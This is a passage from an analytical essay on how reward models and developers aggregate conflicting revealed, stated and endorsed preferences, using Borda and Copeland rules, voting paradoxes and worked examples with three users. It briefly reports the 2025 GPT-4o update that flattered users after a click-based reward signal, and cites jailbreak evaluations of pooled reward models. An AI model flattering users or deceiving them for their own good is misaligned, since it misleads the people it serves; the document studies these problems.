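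On Thoma's interpretation, the gaps in the ranking mean that Joe's desires are too imprecise to rank some options, not that he is irrational. This seems right, and it doesn't require an inner rational agent. But the approach gives the least guidance about people whose choices vary most, and the choice of layer matters most for them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, conclude that economists have not agreed on how to handle inconsistent choices, and argue that economists should openly state the values behind their methods.

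### Matching the layer to the decision

Each argument works better for some decisions than for others, so a natural compromise is to choose the layer to fit the decision. Revealed preferences suit private tastes, such as music, where people choose often, soon find out whether they like the result, and affect few others. Stated preferences suit shared rules, because people can say what they want for everyone. Endorsed preferences suit choices that are hard to undo, where regret would come too late to help and thinking longer is a small burden compared with the harm of a mistake.

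Several of the writers above support a similar approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, so a general-purpose assistant and a narrower tool could follow different ones. Gabriel favours principles that combine several aims, and mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A system could follow a user's choices unless they would harm others, in which case it would apply a common standard.

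However, many decisions fit more than one category. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe share one setting for how much the assistant encourages them. How much encouragement someone likes is a private taste, but because the setting applies to all three, it is also a shared rule. They also use the assistant to talk over their plans, some of which may be irreversible, such as leaving a job or a marriage.

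| Category | Layer it calls for | Winner for Ana, Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Private taste | Revealed | Agree |
| Shared rule | Stated | Neutral |
| Irreversible choice | Endorsed | Challenge |

Whoever assigns a matter to a category therefore also decides which layer of preference counts. If the developer decides, it has an incentive to classify matters as private tastes, because it already has the behavioural data and may earn more when people use the product more. It could do this sincerely, since almost any conversation with an assistant looks private on its own.

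Users could decide the categories instead, but someone would have to choose how to consult them, and that choice would favour one of the layers. A vote relies on stated preferences, while inferring the categories from behaviour relies on revealed ones. Ana might treat encouragement as a private matter in the middle of a conversation and as a serious one after a bad decision. Asking her to reflect before she classifies it would favour the endorsed layer.

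An outside body, such as a regulator or a randomly selected panel of citizens, would at least not profit from the answer, but it would still have to make value judgments. Mill's harm principle doesn't remove the need for them, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate the standards for AI systems. That would involve more people in these judgments, but someone would still have to decide who is relevant.

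No procedure can avoid this regress entirely, but the body can limit the damage by publishing its categories and reasons before anyone has calculated which option wins on each layer. It then can't choose a category to get the result it wants. People who think it has misclassified a decision should also be able to challenge the classification, especially if the body treated the decision as a matter of private taste and they later found they could not undo it.

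## What a reward model does when the layers are mixed

A developer can match the layer to the decision only if it knows which layer its data come from. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out the standard format for training a reward model, in which each example contains only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A click, a quick rating and a considered judgment can all take this form. The fitting process resolves any conflicts between them, which Conitzer and colleagues consider an opaque or even flawed way to aggregate preferences. Under idealised conditions, this process ranks answers by Borda score.

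### Why the model ranks answers by Borda score

Take one prompt and a fixed set of answers. Let *P(x, y)* be the share of comparisons that x wins against y, and let *s(x)* be the score the model gives x. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a predicted share of wins, *σ(s(x) − s(y))*, where *σ(t)* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed results most likely, which are the scores that minimise

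$$L(s) = -\sum_{x \ne y} P(x,y)\,\log \sigma\big(s(x)-s(y)\big).$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that these scores put the answers in Borda order. The proof for the case where every pair is equally common is as follows.

1. If the developer raises the score of x slightly and leaves the others alone, *L* changes at the rate

$$\sum_{y \ne x} \Big[\sigma\big(s(x)-s(y)\big) - P(x,y)\Big],$$

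   which is the predicted wins of x minus its actual wins.

2. At the best fit this rate is zero for every answer, since otherwise a small change in the score would improve the fit. Each answer's average predicted share of wins therefore equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score.

3. Suppose x has a higher score than y. The model then predicts that x does better than y against every other answer, and that x beats y more than half the time. So x has the higher average predicted share.

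4. Predicted and actual averages are equal, so x also has the higher Borda score. By the same reasoning, answers with equal scores have equal Borda scores.

For example, in the revealed preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe, Agree beats Neutral, Agree beats Challenge and Neutral beats Challenge, each by two people to one. The best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for Agree, 0 for Neutral and −0.47 for Challenge. With these scores, the model predicts that Agree wins 61.5% of the time against Neutral and 71.8% against Challenge. The true figure in both cases is 67%, which is the average of the two predictions.

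The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. The proof assumes that there are enough comparisons to determine every *P(x, y)* exactly, that the model can give each answer any score, and that every answer is compared with the same pool of answers. It also assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite, which is false on the stated layer because Agree loses every comparison there and the fit keeps improving as its score falls. A small penalty on extreme scores keeps them finite, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the ranking still follows the Borda score.

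Real reward models violate the assumption about free scores, because one set of parameters has to score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can violate even the unanimity principle, ranking y above x when every rater prefers x. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the model may get the unanimous one wrong if others are more numerous or affect the fit more.

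### Taking the majority's answer first

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins under the Borda count, with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five like blue best.

The result changes if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model. Blue, which beats both other colours, then gets the highest score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted to majority labels ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by a majority, which is a voting rule known as Copeland's rule. An option that beats every other by a majority always comes first under Copeland's rule, but not always under Borda's.

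Xiao and colleagues also point out that in practice a comparison usually has only one rater, so that rater's label is automatically the majority label. They argue that this helps explain why training on human feedback works well. But a majority of labels need not match a majority of people. Suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair of colours. Red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time.

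The colour example also shows that Borda is sensitive to near-duplicates. Red and green are next to each other in everyone's ranking, as two wordings of the same answer might be. With only red and blue, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding green helps red more than it helps blue, because everybody prefers red to green. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many such variants, so an answer's score can depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample.

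### The layer as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company asks users of a college admissions chatbot whether they like seeing information about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and prefer other content, replies that include the information lose 80% of their comparisons, however much it matters to the other users. Income is hidden context here because it affects the users' answers, but the model receives only the prompts, the replies and the comparison results.

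Hidden context can also include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and whatever made a choice irrational. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model averages over all of this context by Borda score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates the result with each context weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

The layer behind a comparison fits this definition. Ana picks Agree over Challenge in the usage logs and Challenge over Agree when she looks back, but the model gets no record of which is which. Let *w* be the share of all comparisons that come from person *i* on layer *ℓ*, and let *B* be the Borda score that this person's ranking on that layer gives an option. If every person and layer covers the same mix of pairs, the model ranks options by

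$$\text{Borda}(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{\ell} w_{i\ell}\, B_{i\ell}(x).$$

The model therefore aggregates over people and layers in a single step, and the amount of data from each acts as its weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the model will normally still rank options by their average utility if the hidden context only adds independent random noise of the same kind to every option. A change of layer, however, favours particular options. In the three-user example, moving from endorsed to revealed preferences helps Agree and hurts Challenge.

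### How the share of data picks the winner

Suppose the developer trains one reward model on comparisons between the three settings, with equal amounts of data from Ana, Ben and Chloe. The table shows the sum of each setting's shares of wins against the other two, which is twice its Borda score.

| Layer | Agree | Neutral | Challenge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 | Agree |
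| Stated | 0 | 5/3 | 4/3 | Neutral |
| Endorsed | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 | Challenge |

If a share *r* of the data is revealed and the rest is endorsed, the totals are

$$\text{Agree} = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}r, \qquad \text{Neutral} = 1, \qquad \text{Challenge} = \tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}r.$$

Challenge wins when *r* is below one half, and Agree wins when it is above. At exactly one half, all three settings tie. Majority labels would give the same threshold, because Agree's share of wins against each rival is (1 + *r*)/3, which also passes one half at *r* = 1/2. If the remaining data are half stated and half endorsed, Neutral wins until the revealed share reaches three-quarters, and then Agree wins.

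*r* is likely to be high, because usage logs are a by-product of running the service, while considered judgments take people's time. Suppose the developer has 100,000 comparisons from logs and 2,000 from interviews in which people looked back on their decisions. Then *r* is about 98%, and Agree beats Challenge by 1.32 to 0.68. Habits count fifty times as much as considered judgments, even if nobody at the company chose that weighting. Doubling the number of interviews would lower *r* only to 96%.

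Companies can also collect direct comparisons cheaply by showing ordinary users two answers side by side. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is from how often they favour the stronger of two models, then keeping only the attentive users' labels. This should remove some careless clicks, but the remaining labels still reflect the same layer of preference, and the filter could also exclude people who prefer the weaker model's manner.

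The result also depends on which pairs the interviews cover. Suppose each pair of settings has the same number of comparisons, and the interviews supply half the data for Agree against Challenge but none for the other pairs. Agree and Challenge then tie in direct comparisons, but the other pairs still depend only on the logs, so Agree wins overall with 7/6, ahead of Neutral with 1 and Challenge with 5/6. Interviewing people only about the conflict that matters most would not be enough to change the winner.

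A person's share of the data affects the result in the same way. Even if all the data come from logs, Challenge wins once Chloe supplies more than half. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who understand the rule could exploit it through the labels they give and the comparisons they choose to provide.

A small difference in scores can have a large effect on the finished system. At *r* = 0.6, the best-fitting score for Agree is only about 0.18 higher than the score for Challenge. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised account, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score gap × training strength). If the language model starts out equally likely to agree or to challenge, a strength of 1 makes agreeing 1.2 times as likely as challenging, and a strength of 20 makes it about 35 times as likely.

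In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

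This real case differs from the example because OpenAI combines several reward signals whose relative weights it can set, rather than pooling everything in one model. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Still, adding quick approval as a signal probably helped make the model more flattering, and the trial could not reveal the problem because it relied on similar signals.

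### People first or layers first

A developer could avoid pooling by settling the conflict in steps, but the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose three people compare x with y, and each step is decided by majority. Person 1 prefers x in statements and choices but y on reflection. Person 2 prefers x in choices and on reflection but y in statements. Person 3 always prefers y. If the developer first combines each person's three preferences and then counts people, x wins two to one. If the developer first counts people within each layer and then combines the layers, y wins two to one, because x has a majority only in choices.

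| | Revealed | Stated | Endorsed | Majority of the person's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | x | x | y | x |
| Person 2 | x | y | x | x |
| Person 3 | y | y | y | y |
| Majority of people | x | y | y | |

If the developer first takes the majority of each person's three preferences, persons 1 and 2 count as preferring x, and x wins by two people to one. If the developer first takes the majority within each layer, y has the majority in the stated and endorsed layers and wins by two layers to one. Both methods start from the same nine preferences.

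This is Ostrogorski's paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) traces it to a 1902 work by Moisei Ostrogorski, who criticised representation through political parties. In the usual version, voters support the party they agree with on most issues, yet the winning party holds the minority view on most issues. Here the layers correspond to the issues, and x and y to the parties.

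Grandi also gives a stronger version with five voters. If we apply it to layers, one person prefers x only in behaviour, another only in statements and a third only on reflection, while the other two prefer x on all three. A majority of three to two then favours x on every layer, yet three of the five people prefer y on two of the three layers. A developer who checks each layer separately and finds that they all agree could still be choosing an option that most people reject on most layers.

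A reward model pools the preferences from all people and layers instead of settling either first. With equal data from each person and layer in the example of three people, there are five preferences for y and four for x, so y wins. Settling layers first also gives y there, but pooling can pick an option that loses under both orders. Suppose all three people choose x in practice, person 1 also states and endorses a preference for x, and the other two state and endorse a preference for y. Pooling gives x, with five preferences out of nine. Settling people first gives y, because two people prefer y on most layers, and settling layers first also gives y, because two layers have a majority for it.

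There is a good case for resolving the conflicts within each person's preferences before combining preferences across people. This approach treats a conflict between someone's habits and judgments as theirs to resolve, and it gives everyone one vote however much data they produce. But a developer can do this only with records that show which comparisons came from the same person, and anonymous pooled data lack that information.

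### Keeping the layers apart

The simplest remedy is to label each comparison with its layer. The developer could then fit the model to each layer separately and would find that Agree wins on one and Challenge on another. The developer could also choose how much weight each layer gets, instead of leaving that to the amount of data from each.

Labels can be wrong, however, since paid ratings fit partly in more than one layer and an "endorsed" answer may be a preference the person constructed in response to the question. It would be safer to record how the developer obtained each comparison, such as from a click, a paid rating or an interview a month later. People who disagree about which layer a comparison belongs to would then still know how it was obtained.

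With labels, a developer can train a separate reward model for each kind of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues did something similar with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested each model on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer) and on ordinary questions about which answer is more helpful.

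| Training data | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two, and its single score doesn't show when the criteria conflict. With separate models, a developer could reject harmful answers first and then choose the most helpful of the rest. Helpfulness and harmlessness are criteria rather than layers, but pooling layers creates the same statistical problem. The experiments tested how reward models score answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores behaves.

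Separate models also let the developer handle each kind of data differently. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user copies an answer only if they both like it and bother to act. Suppose 80% of users like an answer that challenges their plan, but only 5% of those users copy it, while 50% like a ready-made message and 60% of those copy it. Then 4% of all users copy the challenge and 30% copy the message, although more users like the challenge. A model trained on the logs has to correct for how often users copy the answers they like, whereas a model trained on interview answers doesn't.

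Another approach infers the groups without labels. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that each comparison comes from one of several hidden subpopulations, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each. This could work well for separating people with different preferences, but it may not separate the layers. On the revealed and endorsed layers, Ana, Ben and Chloe have only two rankings between them, Agree–Neutral–Challenge and the reverse. Ana's clicks and Ben's considered judgments give the same ranking, so a model with two groups would put them together. It would separate people who currently favour Agree from people who currently favour Challenge, but it would not separate clicks from considered judgments.

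*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about allocating humanitarian aid, uses recorded information about the context instead. The paper warns that a single reward model fitted to judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds. A developer could include the source of each comparison in the same way, though the tests of *AllotNet* used a synthetic population.

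If nobody recorded the context, the reward model can at least give a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean *μ* and a variance *v*, and predicts

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right),$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the prediction is 84% when both variances are 0.5, but only 69% when both are 2. A high variance means that judgments of an answer depend heavily on something missing from the data.

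In the tests with Anthropic's dataset, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the model trained on helpfulness and 77% for the one trained on harmlessness. For the pooled data, the figure fell to 53%. A developer can tell from a drop like this that the data contain a conflict, but not whether the conflict is between people, criteria or layers.

The developer can also use the range to rank answers cautiously, by a low estimate of each answer's score instead of the mean. With another version of the method, this cut the share of jailbreaks for which the model ranked the harmful answer higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The ordinary pooled model ranked the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks and was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness, so the cautious ranking was safer than the pooled model but slightly less accurate.

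This kind of caution should favour Neutral when Agree and Challenge are tied, since all three people rank Neutral second on both the revealed and the endorsed layers. But the model can't learn this from the pooled comparisons. At *r* = 1/2, every setting wins exactly half its comparisons with every other, so equal means fit the results perfectly whatever the variances are. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover how preferences vary across a population. If the developer had grouped the comparisons by person and source, it would see that anyone who ranks Agree above Neutral also ranks Neutral above Challenge, and vice versa, so Neutral is always in the middle.

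## Rules for combining the layers

A developer who keeps the layers separate still has to combine them. The developer could weight the layers, act only where they agree, rule out some preferences or outcomes from the start, or let each person choose which layer represents them.

People who know the rule may try to exploit it. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule accepts any rankings, can elect at least three different options and doesn't use chance, then either one voter always decides the outcome or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. But rules differ in who can gain and how.

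### Weighting the layers

The simplest rule multiplies each layer's scores by a weight and adds the results. If the revealed scores of Ana, Ben and Chloe get a weight of *r* and their endorsed scores get 1 − *r*, the totals are

$$\text{Agree} = 9 + 11r, \qquad \text{Neutral} = 17 - 2r, \qquad \text{Challenge} = 20 - 11r.$$

Challenge wins when *r* is below 1/3, Neutral wins between 1/3 and 8/13 (about 0.62), and Agree wins above 8/13. At *r* = 1/2, Neutral has 16 points and the others have 14.5 each. A reward model fitted to an even mix of comparisons produced a three-way tie, because the comparisons recorded which setting each person preferred but not by how much.

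The developer still needs a reason to choose one weight over another. If both layers measured the same underlying preference with independent random errors, the best weights would be inversely proportional to the variance of those errors, so the more accurate layer would count for more. If behaviour is typically off by 2 points and considered judgment by 1, *r* should be (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 0.2, and Challenge wins. But Ana's score for Agree is 9 in her behaviour and 1 on reflection, a gap that random error is unlikely to explain. Her weighted average of 2.6 may describe neither her habits nor her considered view.

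*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a paper on recommender systems, assesses each kind of user behaviour by how well it indicates what the user values, how noisy it is, and how easily content producers can influence it. A like is a better indicator of value than a click, because people also click on things they don't value much. But judging how well a behaviour indicates value requires an independent way of knowing what people value. If the developer uses considered judgments as the standard, the endorsed layer passes this test by definition, so the test can't justify giving it more weight.

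A developer could instead set *r* to its own confidence that revealed preferences should count. At 30% confidence it would choose Challenge and at 40% it would choose Neutral, although few people could justify picking one of those figures over the other. Publishing the range of weights for which each option wins would be more informative. Here, a developer whose confidence is near 50% can choose Neutral without settling on an exact number.

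All of this assumes that a point means the same on both layers. Any sum of scores compares the strength of different people's preferences, which social choice theory usually rules out, as Elster (1986) explains in *The market and the forum*. A weighted sum of the layers also compares each person's scores on one layer with their scores on the other.

We have little reason to expect the scales to match. When a noisy-choice model infers scores from behaviour, more consistent choices produce larger gaps, so someone who always picks the same font gets a large gap between fonts even if they hardly care. Interview scores depend on how people use a ten-point scale. If the developer had used a behaviour scale that doubled every revealed score, Agree would win under an even split, with 24.5 points to 23.5 for Neutral and 19 for Challenge.

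One remedy is to rescale each person's scores on each layer to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Challenge then wins only when *r* is below about 0.1, rather than 1/3. But rescaling treats everyone as caring equally about the outcome on every layer, so it exaggerates the preferences of people who care little.

Adding scores also rewards exaggeration. At *r* = 1/2, Neutral wins when everyone is sincere. But Chloe, who ranks Challenge first on every layer, can change her endorsed scores from 1/6/9 to 1/1/10, and Challenge then wins with 15 points to 14.5 for Agree and 13.5 for Neutral. If Ben then changes his from 7/6/3 to 10/1/1, Agree wins with 16 points to 14 for Challenge and 11 for Neutral, and Chloe ends up with her least preferred setting.

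Chloe could also influence the revealed layer by abandoning conversations whenever the assistant agrees with her. That takes more effort than giving a false answer, but businesses that depend on the scores have a stronger reason to do it. In the model in *Choosing the Right Weights*, producers adapt their content to whatever the weights reward, so a weight that suits today's content may not suit what producers make in response.

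### Acting only where the layers agree

A developer who can't justify any particular weights could rank one option above another for a person only when all of that person's layers agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed the rule for inconsistent choices that Thoma defends, under which x beats y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

$$x \, P^{*} \, y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every observed } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X.$$

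Here *C(X, d)* is what the person is willing to choose from menu *X* under condition *d*. A condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner would consider irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the default option or how someone presents the information. If *x* beats *y* in this sense, the person unambiguously prefers *x*.

These preferences can't form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, and the person had to choose one of the three. They could not choose b with a available, c with b available, or a with c available. That would leave them nothing to choose, so the three rankings can't all hold.

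The proof relies on the choice from the full menu, because choices between pairs can form a cycle. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a from the menu of three. Because the person sometimes chooses a when c is available, the rule does not rank c above a, and there is no cycle. It still ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked relative to each other. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can rank a pair this one leaves unranked without sometimes overruling what the person chose.

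Bernheim and Rangel's rule applies the unanimity principle within a single person, as if each condition were a separate self with a veto. If a person faces the same menus under every condition and chooses consistently within each, x beats y exactly when x ranks above y under every condition. They then apply the principle between people, rejecting an outcome only if everyone unambiguously prefers the same alternative to it.

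Their rule uses only choices, so treating the three layers as conditions extends it. The extended rule still can't produce cycles, since the pairs on which several consistent rankings agree can't form one. Their main justification, respect for people's choices, is harder to apply to the extended rule, because an answer on a questionnaire can cancel a preference that a person has shown in every choice they made.

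The extended rule gives the following results for the three users:

| Person | Rankings on which all three layers agree |
|---|---|
| Ana | None |
| Ben | Neutral above Challenge |
| Chloe | Challenge above Neutral above Agree |

If the developer rejects a setting only when all three people unambiguously prefer the same alternative, it can't reject anything. A looser rule, which is not Bernheim and Rangel's, would reject a setting if at least one person unambiguously prefers an alternative and nobody unambiguously prefers the setting to that alternative. This rule rejects Agree, because Chloe prefers both alternatives to it and neither Ana nor Ben unambiguously disagrees. Neutral and Challenge remain, because Ben and Chloe disagree about which is better.

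The looser rule takes influence away from people whose layers conflict. Ben puts Agree first in his behaviour and on reflection, but his questionnaire answer cancels his objection to excluding it. Ana has no influence. The looser rule can also bring back cycles. Suppose one person's only unambiguous preference is for a over b, another's is for b over c, and a third's is for c over a. The rule then rejects all three options.

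Under the looser rule, Ben could save Agree by changing his questionnaire answer to match his behaviour, so the rule rewards people for appearing consistent. The strict rule is even easier to exploit, because anyone can protect an option by ranking it first on a single layer.

Even if everyone is honest, relying on agreement often leaves the developer without a decision, because each added layer or condition can only remove some of a person's rankings. Bernheim and Rangel analyse people who give extra weight to the present, so that their plans change as time passes. Suppose someone values anything later than today at 95% of what it would be worth today, and otherwise doesn't discount the future. If every way of arranging their decisions counts, the formula implies that a benefit in 30 days unambiguously beats one today only if it is about 4.7 times as large. For a benefit a year away, the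 factor is about 135 million. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may then be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

Discarding misunderstood choices, as they suggest, would remove some of this ambiguity. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know traffic comes from the right, and this doesn't mean they want to be run over. But Ana may understand all three settings and still want different ones at different times. A developer who can't rank the settings will probably keep the current one, which gives a lot of power to whoever chose it.

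### Filtering preferences before counting them

Another approach is to exclude some preferences before counting the rest. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, contrasts this with relying on rights, which restrict the results of collective decisions. A right to worship, for example, stops a majority from banning a minority's religion. Goodin objects that the majority's contempt would still have counted as a legitimate consideration, which already shows disrespect for the minority, so he would rather exclude it.

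Goodin wants to justify this filtering by people's own preferences as far as possible, and he gives five grounds. A choice may misrepresent what someone wants, for instance because they lacked information. People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same. Someone may wish they didn't have a certain desire. Someone may also have a preference they don't acknowledge, such as a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt but whose plans depend on staying healthy. Finally, following Harsanyi, Goodin argues that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and sympathy can't oblige us to help sadists cause suffering.

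Some of these grounds are closer to people's own views than others. The driver may have considered the risk and accepted it, and the argument from sympathy is based on the purpose of aggregation rather than anything the sadist wants. Goodin also argues that sadists implicitly want public policy to respect their victims' dignity, because humiliating people is satisfying only if society recognises that they have dignity to lose. This argument is ingenious but unconvincing, since a sadist could want society to respect people in general but make an exception for the victims.

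A developer who discards a preference also has to decide what to put in its place. Suppose it starts from everyone's revealed scores but discards Ana's because she disowns them on reflection. If it leaves her out, Agree wins with 11 points from Ben and Chloe, against 10 for Neutral and 8 for Challenge. If it uses her endorsed scores instead, Challenge wins with 16 points, against 15 for Neutral and 12 for Agree. Goodin would count the preferences people wish they had, which favours Challenge. But this gives the endorsed layer complete priority over the revealed one whenever a person disowns their behaviour.

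People also filter their own preferences when they decide together. Goodin cites research on village meetings in Thailand, where people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and concern for the community mattered more as the discussion went on. Asking people for their preferences as citizens, in front of others, might therefore remove some selfish preferences without any official having to judge those preferences.

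A filter that examines people's reasons encourages them to give respectable ones, so it might also just teach people to hide objectionable preferences. Someone who wants an assistant to avoid discussing a minority's religion may say they are worried about public safety. Goodin proposes that parliaments ban insults against groups of citizens during debates, but he concedes that legislators could still pass discriminatory laws for motives that everyone knew. He values the ban mainly as a gesture of respect. An AI developer needs more than that, because a disguised preference changes the totals as much as an open one.

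### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want some requirements to hold whatever people prefer. An AI system should try to solve the user's problem competently, subject to three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mainly mean not helping people undermine the rule of law, for example by fabricating evidence or arranging bribes. The system must not break a constraint to please the user or get a better result, and it should refuse if no useful answer meets all three. Within these limits, preferences still determine matters of style and local custom, and trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

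Their case for the floor starts from a conflict between layers. People say they want accurate and honest AI but reward agreement when they rate answers. Kazeev and Phan also worry that an assistant trained on local preferences would help people pay bribes wherever bribery is normal. They cite a European survey in which 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That figure is weak evidence about preferences, because people can believe bribery works and still wish it didn't.

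For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the floor rules out Agree whenever the assistant would have to praise a plan it thinks is bad. A version of Agree that encouraged users without saying anything false or misleading might pass. Neutral and Challenge should both pass, so the developer would still need another rule to choose between them.

One form of the paternalism objection to the proposal is that a system trained to produce good outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan reply that honesty is a constraint rather than one goal among several, so no benefit can justify lying. Like an honest doctor, the system can decide what to emphasise and when to mention it, but it can't make things up.

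This deals with deception but not with overruling people. Kazeev and Phan would keep the ban on benevolent deception even if humanity would approve of it after ideal reflection, so the floor takes priority over the endorsed layer as well as the revealed one. They defend this partly by arguing that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They also answer the objection that aggregated preferences have a democratic legitimacy that the floor lacks. They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that developers actually aggregate the preferences of whichever raters their budgets covered.

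Another objection is that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each requirement has a test other than popularity. The test for forecasts, for example, is whether they turn out right, and the test for a model's stated confidence is whether it matches the model's internal probabilities. They concede that choosing such tests is part of a tradition, and they want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that people can challenge it.

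These replies work best for factual accuracy. They work less well for competence, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success. During a conversation Ana's goal may be reassurance, but a year later she may wish she had looked for criticism. The developer still has to choose which layer's goal the assistant should serve.

The constraints also seem too weak for some of the cases Kazeev and Phan use to support them. They note that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and that it is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. In those places, an assistant could advise a parent to smack a child without breaking the law or saying anything it believes is false. Evidence that smacking is harmful would count against the advice only if the developer puts the child's welfare above the parent's goal of obedience. The three constraints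 don't cover that judgment about whose interests matter.

People can't move a fixed floor by misreporting their preferences, but they can misdescribe a request, for instance by calling a bribe a consultancy fee. Kazeev and Phan also accept that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they settle for a standard of integrity that is higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute. Users' behaviour therefore still affects how strictly developers enforce the floor. Governments have even more influence. If a law requires models to endorse a false claim, no answer meets all the constraints, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

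### Letting each person choose a layer

Under all of these rules, someone other than the user decides how much each layer counts. A developer could instead ask Ana, Ben and Chloe which layer represents them best, and add up the scores from the layers they name. Suppose Ben names his behaviour and Chloe names her considered judgments. The winner then depends on Ana:

| Layer Ana names | Agree | Neutral | Challenge | Winner |
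|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 18 | 17 | 12 | Agree |
| Stated | 11 | 20 | 17 | Neutral |
| Endorsed | 10 | 17 | 19 | Challenge |

Ana had no influence when only unambiguous preferences counted, and now she can make any of the settings win. That seems fairer to her, but Bernheim and Rangel give a reason to doubt that her answer can settle which layer should count. Choosing between one's own choices is itself a choice, made under its own conditions. Suppose someone prefers y when planning ahead but x when the moment comes. If they decide beforehand which preference to follow, they are again planning ahead, which favours y. Asking them how they want to make that decision only adds another level, and their answers at different levels may conflict.

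People may also be wrong about which source represents them better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, participants were not significantly better than chance at picking the agent that predicted them better, and they greatly overestimated the difference between the two agents. They chose before seeing the lotteries that would test the agents, so feedback might have helped. A developer could let people try out what each layer leads to before they choose, and let them change their minds afterwards. Failing to pick the better predictor is also a weak reason to take the choice away from people, since someone may want an agent to follow their instructions precisely because they dislike their habits.

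Letting people choose a layer also gives them a new way to manipulate the result. Suppose Ana names her behaviour, Chloe names her considered judgments, and Ben believes that his own considered judgments represent him best. If he says so, Agree and Neutral tie with 17 points each. If he names his behaviour instead, Agree wins 18 to 17, because his scores on that layer are further apart. The developer would struggle to detect this, since every score he submits is accurate. Using only people's rankings of the settings would remove Ben's advantage but ignore how strongly anyone feels.

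## How the choice of layer affects the worst-off

Maximin would also need more information than rankings provide, because it evaluates each option by its worst-off person and rankings don't show who that is. On reflection, Ana and Chloe both rank Challenge first, Neutral second and Agree third, so their rankings don't show which of them would be worse off under Neutral. Their scores for Neutral, 5 for Ana and 6 for Chloe, show that Ana would be, provided that a point means the same for both.

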